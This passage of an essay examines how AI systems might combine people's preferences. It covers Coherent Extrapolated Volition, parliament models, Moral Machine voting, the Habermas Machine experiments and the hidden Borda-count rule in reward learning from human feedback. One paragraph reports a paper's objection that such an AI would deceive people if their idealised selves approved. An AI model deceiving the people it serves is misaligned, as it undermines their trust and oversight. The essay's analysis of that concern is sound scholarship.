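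Sobel also objects that a perfected adviser might see the ordinary person's life as so limited that death would be better. A reader of the Arbital page proposes restricting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see the present self as misinformed rather than hopeless. This restriction seems sensible, but the designer would have to choose it before consulting the adviser.

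CEV's defenders can say that these objections matter less for an AI than for a theory of what is good, because the theory has to identify what is good for a person, while an AI needs only a reasonable estimate. The AI could extrapolate many versions of someone, from different ages and along different paths, and let them vote and bargain. This may well give better advice than any single version would, but the designer would then need a voting rule even for one person.

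Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, think the approach is promising despite such problems. They argue that reflection may remove contradictions from a person's values and simplify them, and that using extrapolated values allows moral progress after the AI starts work. They suggest that the contradictions may come partly from the brain having several systems for valuing things, only one of which supports careful planning. If people would endorse that system on reflection, researchers might learn to read their values from it. Muehlhauser and Helm leave open whose values to extrapolate and how, and consider the clause about growing up together especially vulnerable.

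### Would wiser people still disagree?

If everyone's extrapolated wishes were the same, nobody would need a rule for combining them. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect more agreement than we see today. Some disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which knowing more and thinking better would correct. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things. People who love everyone want compatible things, so their wishes add up.

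In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If both learned that neither exists, their desires might converge to some degree. Johnny, Abir and the al-Qaeda programmers would all reject the example's assumption that neither exists, though an AI would presumably have to reach some view of the facts. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the broader idea that humanity has one hidden goal for an AI to discover. It discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist are persuaded by each other's arguments and stop trying to impose their moralities. That could happen, but the story doesn't show that it would.

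Suppose people's extrapolated views do not fully converge, and three well-informed people still disagree. The AI could end ageing for everyone, but should do so only if two claims are true. Claim P is that ageing is bad for people. Claim Q is that changing everyone's biology without asking each person is acceptable.

| Person | Accepts P? | Accepts Q? | Wants the AI to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
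| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts P and a majority accepts Q, so an AI that follows the majority on the reasons should act. An AI that follows the majority on the action itself should not act, because two of the three people oppose it. All three people are consistent and none has overlooked a fact, so in Yudkowsky's terms nobody is muddled. Yet the majority's answers on P, Q and the action contradict one another, and more knowledge would remove the contradiction only if it changed somebody's mind.

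CEV as Yudkowsky describes it would probably not act here, because it depends on agreement between wishes and is easily stopped by a "no". That settles the case by counting people's conclusions instead of their votes on each reason. A defender of voting on reasons could object that humanity has accepted both reasons for acting and that the AI is ignoring them. If the three people knew which result each method would give, a vote on the method would only repeat their disagreement.

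Requiring more agreement does not remove the problem. Suppose an action depends on 20 claims, and 100 people each reject one of them, with five people rejecting each claim. Every claim then has 95% support, but nobody supports the action. Only requiring unanimity on every claim would guarantee that the two methods never conflict in this way, but that would let one person block almost anything.

### Finding a common scale

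Measuring how strongly people want things could help with some disagreements. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, considered cases where people's beliefs converge but their preferences don't. Arrow's theorem applies if the AI has only rankings. He argued that neurons' firing rates also encode the strength of people's desires, so an AI could use those strengths and avoid the theorem.

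Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, replied that this missed the main difficulty, which is that there is no natural way to put different people's utilities on one scale. Dai thought it morally indefensible to use whatever scale a brain happens to contain. Another commenter asked what would happen if people altered their minds to want everything 100 times as strongly. They would make the same choices as before but have far more influence on a group.

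One solution is to put everyone's ratings on a standard scale, but the choice of scale can change the winner, as it does for Ruth and Omar. If the AI stretches each person's ratings so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, D beats C by 1.29 to 1.25. If it instead gives both sets of ratings the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread, C wins by about 4.14 to 4.06. Both methods treat Ruth and Omar alike and stop people from gaining influence by inflating their ratings. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, from early 2025, criticises the variance method and others like it, even on the optimistic assumption that the AI knows each person's utilities perfectly.

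Another option is Harsanyi's comparison of whole lives, which relies on what philosophers call extended preferences. But people may compare lives differently, and Greaves and Lederman (2016) show in *Aggregating extended preferences* that combining their comparisons leads to a problem related to Arrow's theorem. They recommend looking for rules that give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. So a group that has agreed to compare lives may still need someone to choose a rule.

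### A parliament and its disagreement point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a parliament to handle uncertainty between moral theories. Each theory gets delegates, who can use most of their limited influence on the issues they care about most. Arbital applies the model to people. If a small minority cares deeply about protecting animals and most others care little about harming them, the minority can get its way on that issue without taking control of the AI. The parliament model is more specific than the suggestion that 10% might outweigh 60%, and it does not require an official judgement of how strongly each side feels.

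Bostrom's original version assumed that a randomly chosen delegate would decide everything if the delegates failed to agree. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page accepting an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 99 people would use the future in ways worth 1 unit to each of them. A hundredth person sincerely wants to make the others suffer, which would be worth −100 to each of them. With a random dictator, each of the 99 can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give the hundredth person all the resources in return for a promise not to hurt them, which is worth 0.

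This is Matthew's threat advantage on a much larger scale. Extrapolation might make such a person kinder, but a designer could not count on it. Yudkowsky agreed that the random dictator was a bad starting point. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably notice the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also thought that attempting CEV had probably never been a good idea for people of ordinary human intelligence.

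A different disagreement point might avoid this disaster. If the AI did nothing when the delegates failed to agree, the 99 would start from 0 and the one person could no longer demand everything. But doing nothing favours people who are content with the world as it is, and anyone could delay help for people who are suffering now by refusing to agree. Whoever chooses the disagreement point has to weigh these risks before the extrapolated delegates can discuss the choice.

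### Limits and moving targets

Several recent works, like CEV, consider people's present wishes unreliable, but they reject the idea of a single endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as an early version of its aim to help people flourish, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It expects many people and organisations to pursue different goals, and proposes that AI help them throughout. CEV also leaves room for variety, as the pizza toppings example shows, so the two disagree more about whether any one system should work out what everyone agrees on.

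*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes three problems in choosing a target for AI: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want, and dealing with a target that changes over time. CEV can help with the last two, because it corrects mistaken wishes and allows the procedure to change. It does not avoid the first, since deciding to follow extrapolated wishes is a choice of target. In Baum and Slavkovik's terms, CEV relocates that choice. But if the procedure works, some of the choice moves to other people, who could later replace the target.

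People could also try to manipulate the values that CEV starts from. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns that this could bias an AI that follows society's values, and includes CEV among the approaches at risk. Extrapolation should offer some protection against propaganda that relies on false beliefs, because the improved selves would recognize those beliefs as false. It would offer less against an upbringing that gives people values they would still endorse after reflection. Yudkowsky's procedure has to start from the people who exist when someone switches it on, whatever their upbringing.

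*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, goes further by limiting what even idealised people can change. It objects that under CEV the only test of a right answer is what humanity would want. If idealised people approved of a well-meant deception, the AI would deceive. The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish can override. Above that floor, people could hold different values.

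The paper defends the floor by arguing that people need these things to achieve almost any goal, just as Rawls thought that everyone has a use for income and basic rights. That gives people with very different aims a reason to accept most of it. The case for accuracy and competence is strong, because an AI could not extrapolate people's wishes without them. Honesty is more contestable, and the paper partly admits this when it says that idealised people might not always endorse it. Someone who hides a refugee from the police, for example, needs other people to lie and the rules to fail. Yudkowsky would probably have counted a permanent rule like this among the three in ten that he expected to get wrong.

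## Voting with predicted preferences: the Habermas Machine

Nobody has built CEV, but researchers have built smaller systems that predict what people would choose and count the predictions as votes. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses predicted votes to write statements that people with different opinions can endorse. Two earlier projects used them to choose between options directly.

### Averaging 1.3 million voters

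Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car must kill one of two groups, and the visitor picks which. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18 million such choices from 1.3 million people to build a system that could choose for a car. They meant it only for cases where every technical solution had failed and the law did not determine what to do.

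They described each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers and how many are girls, doctors or dogs. From each voter's answers, a program estimated a weight for every feature. An outcome's score for that voter is the sum of its features multiplied by these weights. If βᵢ is voter *i*'s list of weights, the chance that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(βᵢ · x − βᵢ · z)

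Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal scores give 50% and a lead of one point gives about 84%. The researchers then averaged everyone's weights into a single list, and the system picks the outcome that scores highest under those averaged weights.

They proved that once the voters have been averaged into one model, the voting rule hardly matters. Plurality, the Borda count, Copeland and many other rules would all select the outcome with the highest average score. The rules agree here, unlike in Malkevitch's election, where five rules gave five winners, because the averaging has already combined the voters. Suppose two people score *x* one point above *z*, and a third scores *z* three points above *x*. Then *z* has the higher average, although two of the three prefer *x*. Averaging also needs a common scale, which here depends on how predictable people's answers are. Someone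 who answers consistently gets larger weights, and so more influence, than someone who wavers.

The average model agreed with a Borda count of the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% with ten. Those figures compare models with each other, so they don't show how well either matched the real voters. Each person had answered only about 14 questions, which Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge may be too few.

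*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises a different objection. Edmond Awad, who worked on both the website study and the voting system, had said that the study's original purpose was purely descriptive. Visitors therefore had little reason to expect their answers to be counted as votes on how cars should behave. The researchers also chose the features, which include gender and profession, a choice they concede is contentious.

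### A food charity trains its voters

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers driving, but needier ones may be further away. The participants were staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations who knew the subject and had offered to help design the system. They trained 23 models to rank recipients on their behalf.

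The people who eat the food perhaps had the most at stake, but they did not take part. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead. Lee and colleagues give understandable reasons for this: these people generally know little about how the deliveries work, and the charity had no contact details for them.

Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty and other factors. A program inferred from the answers how much weight the participant gave each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose whether those rules or the inferred model should represent them. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

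The researchers chose the Borda count because it is fairly simple and still works well when the estimated preferences contain errors. Participants generally liked it, although three had difficulty thinking of an alternative (the specialists in Normandy had listed 18). One said, "I guess I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be".

Participants did set the weight of each group's votes. On average they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members shared the 46%, so each had about five times as many votes as a representative of a recipient organisation.

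*WeBuildAI* reports a test of the system on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations receiving least would have got about 20% of donations, compared with 5% under the charity's staff, and the median trip would have been slightly shorter. A staff member still makes the final choice from a list of twelve organisations. One volunteer called the algorithm fair because people had built it together, but she trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the poverty measures she cared about.

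### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. A group of about five people goes through these steps:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
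2. A language model uses the opinions to draft 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a draft. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The people rank those statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings.
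6. Each person privately criticises the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way.
7. The people rank the revised statements, then choose between the best revision and the original winner.

All this takes about 15 minutes per question. The second model was trained on earlier participants' rankings, so it can predict a new person's ranking from only their opinion and, later, their criticism. People can vote down any statement they are shown, but they never see the drafts that lost the predicted vote.

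### Why the Schulze method

The Schulze method uses head-to-head majorities and elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of victories, rating each chain only as strong as its narrowest victory. Suppose nine people rank three statements.

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A B C |
| 3 | C A B |
| 2 | B C A |

A beats B by 7 votes to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. A also beats C indirectly, through B, and the narrowest victory in that chain has six votes. That is more than the five votes for C over A, so A ranks above C. A also beats B with seven votes, while B's only chain to A includes C's five-vote victory, so A ranks above B as well and wins.

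Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because near-copies of a statement do not split the vote, which matters when a language model writes all the candidates. Suppose five of nine people support a lower voting age, and two drafts say so in almost the same words. Under plurality, the five might split three to two, and a single opposing draft would win with four votes. Under Schulze, either supporting draft would still beat the opposing one five to four.

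An earlier version of the system combined predicted scores instead of rankings, using rules that ranged from weighing everyone equally to considering only the least satisfied person. Ruth and Omar faced the same choice. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that combining scores relies on a questionable comparison of how strongly different people feel and may reward those who exaggerate. They add that a designer could change the rule to give minorities more influence. Their reasons for using rankings are good, but the participants did not choose the rule, and a group that wanted to count strength of feeling would have needed a different system.

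### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. One experiment used 75 groups of six. In each group, a randomly chosen member acted as the human mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who had some training but were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer on average, though participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

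Criticism improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68% of comparisons. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked the statements that used the criticisms above those that ignored them.

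Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise when people only read and rated one another's opinions, which suggests that the common statement made a difference. A human mediator may have a similar effect, since views converged similarly in the rounds where the human's statement won.

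The researchers converted opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning to estimate how much the minority and majority each influenced the text. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and had 29% of the influence on the first statements and 36% on the revised ones. But people's own positions moved towards the majority overall, so a minority could gain influence over the statement and still lose supporters.

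Finally, the Sortition Foundation recruited 200 people who resembled the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups on five of the questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
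| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts is weaker, and views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that the statements' political leaning explained the shifts. But the participants heard no experts and spent about 20 minutes on each question, while British Columbia's assembly had spent months on one. The shifts show what people thought after a short exchange of existing opinions, and might not last after a longer one.

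### Predicting an answer now, or after reflection

A system that votes for people can predict what they would say now or what they would want after more thought, and the evidence for the first kind of prediction is much better. In the food charity's project, 14 people answered 50 new questions, each with two options. The learned models matched 56% to 94% of a person's answers, with an average of about 83%. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes Remesh, a consultation platform used in United Nations peacebuilding. Remesh fills in the votes people did not cast, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%.

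Researchers removed parts of the Habermas Machine to see which mattered, and found that the predicted election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. In 2024 their small trained model also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, then an advanced general-purpose model, which was given only instructions. Newer models may have closed that gap. Prediction did not help as clearly in Generative Social Choice, a related system that produces several statements for a group. Participants liked statements written directly by a language model about as much as those from the system's more elaborate method.

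A model with high average accuracy can also pick the wrong winner if it is more accurate for one side than the other. Suppose 55 people prefer X and 45 prefer Y. If a model predicts 80% of both groups correctly, X wins the predicted vote by 53 to 47. If its accuracy rises to 95% for Y's supporters only, its overall accuracy rises to about 87%, but Y wins by about 54 to 46. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues therefore want a model to be equally accurate for everyone. They warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or other languages.

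Most evidence about how reflection changes people's views comes from asking them again after they have thought. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls survey a sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. The results show how one process changed those participants' views, and different briefing papers might have changed them differently. The Habermas Machine's experiments also recorded views before and after, but its second model predicts rankings from what people have already written and does not try to predict how discussion will change their views.

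Researchers could test such a prediction by giving a model only people's first opinions and comparing its forecasts with their final positions. They would also need to compare the forecasts with a guess that nobody changes their mind, because participants reported no change of view in about 60% of rounds. A model could therefore look accurate without having learned anything about reflection.

A further difficulty is that people who have reflected can trust opposite kinds of evidence about what they want, as two people in the food charity's project did. The director of a shelter and food pantry wrote a scoring rule that matched 76% of his answers, while a model trained on his choices matched 90%. He chose the rule, because he thought policy should follow principles and did not trust his case-by-case judgements. A member of the charity's staff had written a rule that favoured poorer areas,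 but she chose the trained model because she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A system that tried to extrapolate their wishes would need to know whether to trust each person's rule or their case-by-case choices, and it could not learn this from how accurately it predicted their quick answers.

### Consensus, knowledge and scale

Several critics question the goal of finding one statement everybody can endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each assume a view of what deliberation is for.

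Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement, and people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing a position. This answers part of the objection, but it also means that strong endorsement is less reliable evidence that people agree on the issue itself. The eight-point rise in group agreement is better evidence that they do.

Generative Social Choice selects several statements instead of one. With 100 people and five statements, it aims to ensure that no group of 20 would all prefer the same missing statement to everything on the list. Large minorities can then see their own view in the result, though someone must decide how many statements to allow.

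*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does not inform its participants. Its designers accept that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement, and recommend using the machine within a larger process. Expert evidence would help, but whoever chose the experts could influence the outcome. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. The machine's participants never talk to one another, which protects them from social pressure but gives them little chance to build trust.

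The experiments used groups of no more than five. For 1,000 residents, the 2026 follow-up suggests 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, then combine the results. Residents could check each stage, but how they are grouped might greatly affect the outcome. If every stage followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents could prevail, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The machine looks for common ground and would probably do better than that, but the views of a small minority spread evenly across the tables could still be lost at the first stage.

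People's time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would depend much more on prediction than the Habermas Machine does, because there people can correct a bad guess when they rank and criticise the statements. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can fix mistakes. The same check would be useful for representatives, but it would take some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

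*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* supports using such systems to inform public debate, but not as the sole basis for binding decisions. That seems right for now, because someone who loses a predicted election can dispute the rule and also say that they would never have voted that way. Voters who cast their own ballots usually can't make the second objection.

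## The voting rule inside reward learning

The designers of the Habermas Machine chose a voting rule and explained why. The developers of ordinary chatbots also train models to predict what people prefer. This training contains a voting rule too, but nobody on the team has to choose it, because developers usually think of the training as measuring how good an answer is.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI companies use it. It works like this:

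1. Raters, often people hired online, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
3. They adjust the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

For the second step, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies chess ratings. If *r(y)* is the score of answer *y*, the model takes the chance that a rater prefers *y* to *z* to be

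P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. The model assumes that each answer has one true quality, which raters judge with some error. That is reasonable when they are checking arithmetic. If raters want different things, each answer still gets only one score, so fitting the scores becomes a rule for combining their preferences.

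### Borda again

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identified the rule as the Borda count. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random answer from the pool, and the fitted rewards rank the answers by this score.

The result holds when developers know exactly what share of raters prefers each answer in every pair, the reward model can give any answer any score without affecting the others, and the pairs are drawn at random from one pool of answers to one prompt. Real developers have relatively few comparisons and use a single network to score everything, so at best they get something close to the Borda count.

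Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The developers pick the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. At the best scores, a small change to any one of them brings no improvement. Differentiating shows that this happens when, for every answer *y*,

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

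The right-hand side is the Borda score of *y*, and the left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for *y*. The left-hand side depends on *y* only through *r(y)* and increases with *r(y)*, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Ernst Zermelo published this equation in 1929, in a paper on calculating tournament results. Treating an upset as luck makes sense in a tournament, but if 45 out of 100 raters disagree with the majority, they may not be mistaken.

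### B beats A in training

Suppose 100 raters judge three answers. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others 55 to 45. If comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie, the average win rates are 0.65 for B, 0.53 for A and 0.32 for C, so training favours B.

The fitted scores are about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. They predict the following choices.

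| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model matches each answer's average win rate exactly but gets every pair wrong. It predicts that most raters prefer B to A, although most prefer A.

Tuning can then enlarge a modest lead. In the ideal case, the chatbot's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(k·r), where *k* is the strength of the tuning. If all three answers start equally likely, B's probability rises to 55% when *k* is 1 and to 93% when *k* is 5.

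One argument for B is that every rater puts it first or second, while 45 of them put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, which tends to produce compromises. They also give the usual complaint that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A developer might well decide that a chatbot for the general public should compromise, but using the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require anyone to make that decision.

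### Small choices that change the winner

Developers often reduce disagreement before fitting the model by collecting several judgements of each pair and keeping only the majority's. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this. The labels for the 100 raters would then be A over B, A over C and B over C, and A would win. This step changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts head-to-head victories, even if the engineer only meant to remove noise from the data. The size of each majority no longer matters, so B's unanimous victory over C counts for no more than A's narrow one.

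The winner also depends on which answers are in the pool. Without C, A beats B by 55 to 45 and training favours A. Adding C makes B win, even though nobody ranks C first and everyone prefers B to it, because beating C by 100 to 0 raises B's average. Arrow's theorem makes this failure of independence hard to avoid. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours. Candidates in an election decide whether to stand, but in reward learning a language model usually writes the answers and the developer decides how many to sample.

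The averages imply that B wins if C makes up more than 10% of the answers in the pool, and A wins if C makes up less. Suppose the pool contains ten wordings of A, ten of B and two of C, and raters do not care about wording. C's share is 9%, so A wins. Adding one more paraphrase of C raises its share to 13%, and B wins.

Raters could also try to exploit the rule. If 36 of the 55 who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this kind of incentive in general. However, raters who see a few pairs each and never meet would find it hard to coordinate.

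Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a fix for the paraphrase problem. They place the answers in a space where similar texts lie close together. They then weight each answer by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer, so several near-copies split roughly the weight that one would have had. They prove that adding another near-copy hardly changes the rewards. They also tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters, and found that near-copies affected the ordinary fit much more than the weighted one.

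This repair favours representing each distinct view, however often the language model produces it. Someone still has to choose the measure of similarity that determines which views are distinct, and that choice can change the winner. B wins if the measure gives C 12% of the space, but A wins if it gives C 8%. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" could be close by one measure and far apart by another.

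### Overruling everybody

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, because an answer that everyone prefers to another gets a higher score. A real reward model may not, because it can't score each answer separately. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for linear models, which give each feature of an answer a fixed weight and add up the results.

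A variation on their example shows how it happens. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Two-thirds of the raters value both equally, and the rest care only about having less detail. Three answers have detail and warmth of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A fourth has a tiny bit less detail than the third and a tiny bit more warmth, with the gain in warmth one and a half times the loss of detail. All the raters prefer the fourth answer to the third.

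The large differences between the other answers almost entirely determine the fitted weights, which are about 0.36 for detail and 0.17 for warmth. At those weights, the fourth answer loses more for its missing detail than it gains for its warmth, so the reward model ranks it below the answer that everyone likes less.

Larger models do not necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that it can also occur with polynomial reward models of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They explain that a model has limited capacity to fit the comparisons, and those that are common or between very different answers influence it more, so a small unanimous preference can be overridden. The proofs show that these failures are possible, but not how often they occur in the much bigger networks in commercial use.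 Complete agreement is also rare among many raters, though it is more likely when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, which some developers use to guide the comparisons.

Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that relies only on majorities must sometimes violate unanimity. Their solution, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, treats unanimous preferences as binding and otherwise favours answers that win many head-to-head contests. It also returns the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and a linear model can express it. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual fitting method and change the data. In an idealised setting, this restores unanimity if the comparisons cover every kind of difference evenly and the differences are equally large, but the model may still go against a consistent majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*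 (2026) presents a more practical algorithm that reduces both kinds of violation but is not guaranteed to eliminate them.

### What comparisons leave out

A developer might care more about how useful a chatbot is on average than about what the majority prefers. But a rater's choice between two answers reveals little about how much the difference matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is federal aid for students from low-income families. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who can't afford college without it.

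In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this kind of loss. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any chatbot could achieve to the average utility the trained one achieves. They give each user utilities between 0 and 1, and assume that a user picks the better answer more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. A number β measures how reliable users are.

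Suppose β is 5. For 32% of users, answer X is worth 1 and answer Y is worth 0. For the other 68%, Y is worth 0.2 and X is worth 0. The 32% almost always choose X, and the 68% choose Y about 73% of the time, so each answer wins about half of the comparisons. X has an average utility of 0.32 and Y only 0.14, but no method could determine that X is better on average from one anonymous comparison per user. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method limited to such data has a distortion of at least about β/2 when β is large.

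The standard fit does worse. If tuning can move the chatbot any distance from the starting model, the chatbot's distortion is at least about β and at most of the order of β². If the chatbot has to stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The problem arises when raters mostly compare each of two mediocre answers with a third, better one. Those comparisons dominate the fit, which can then rank the two mediocre answers in the wrong order. If the starting model hardly ever gives the third answer, tuning has to choose between the two misranked answers.

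A later paper with one of the same authors, Nika Haghtalab, is much more reassuring. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those that the starting model tends to give. If the two match, the standard method, with a cap on extreme rewards, comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. If they don't, the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The earlier result therefore looks like a stronger reason to collect comparisons on the starting model's own answers than to abandon the method.

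Distortion also depends on a value judgement that many theorists reject. It treats one user's 0.2 as a fifth of another user's 1, an interpersonal comparison that Ruth and Omar's ratings could not support. It also counts only the average. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest, though many people would prefer the first. Halpern and colleagues describe recent results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons from each rater would be enough for a developer to pursue a more egalitarian goal. Asking each rater for more comparisons lets the developer consider more goals, and the developer then has to choose one.

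Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a more cautious fix. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range signals that raters disagree or judged by different standards. Developers can then penalise answers with wide ranges, to put avoiding a very bad result for some group ahead of doing slightly better for most. When they trained such a model on a mixture of judgements about helpfulness and harm, the penalty made it much less likely to give higher scores to answers produced by tricks for getting round a chatbot's safety training.

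### Training towards a lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery assigns each answer a probability so that no other lottery beats it on average. This means that if one answer is drawn from the maximal lottery and a second from any other lottery, the margin by which raters prefer the first to the second averages at least zero. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In the example with 100 raters, the chatbot would always give A, whether or not C was in the pool.

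When majorities form a cycle, the maximal lottery divides the probability among the options. Arrow's three people, with their preferences about disarmament and war, would get each policy a third of the time. In the Habermas Machine example, where the majorities of nine people formed a cycle, the Schulze method picked A. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 3/9, B 1/9 and C 5/9, which makes C the most likely answer. Both methods respect majorities, but they can give different results when majorities conflict.

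Developers can train a chatbot this way with Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the single score. They train the chatbot in a game against other versions of itself, aiming for one whose answers raters would prefer to any rival's at least half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this approximates a maximal lottery, and in controlled experiments it followed majorities and coped with cycles better than standard training. Gölz and colleagues prove that it also has the lowest possible distortion, about β/2, even when the chatbot must stay close to its starting model. Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can.

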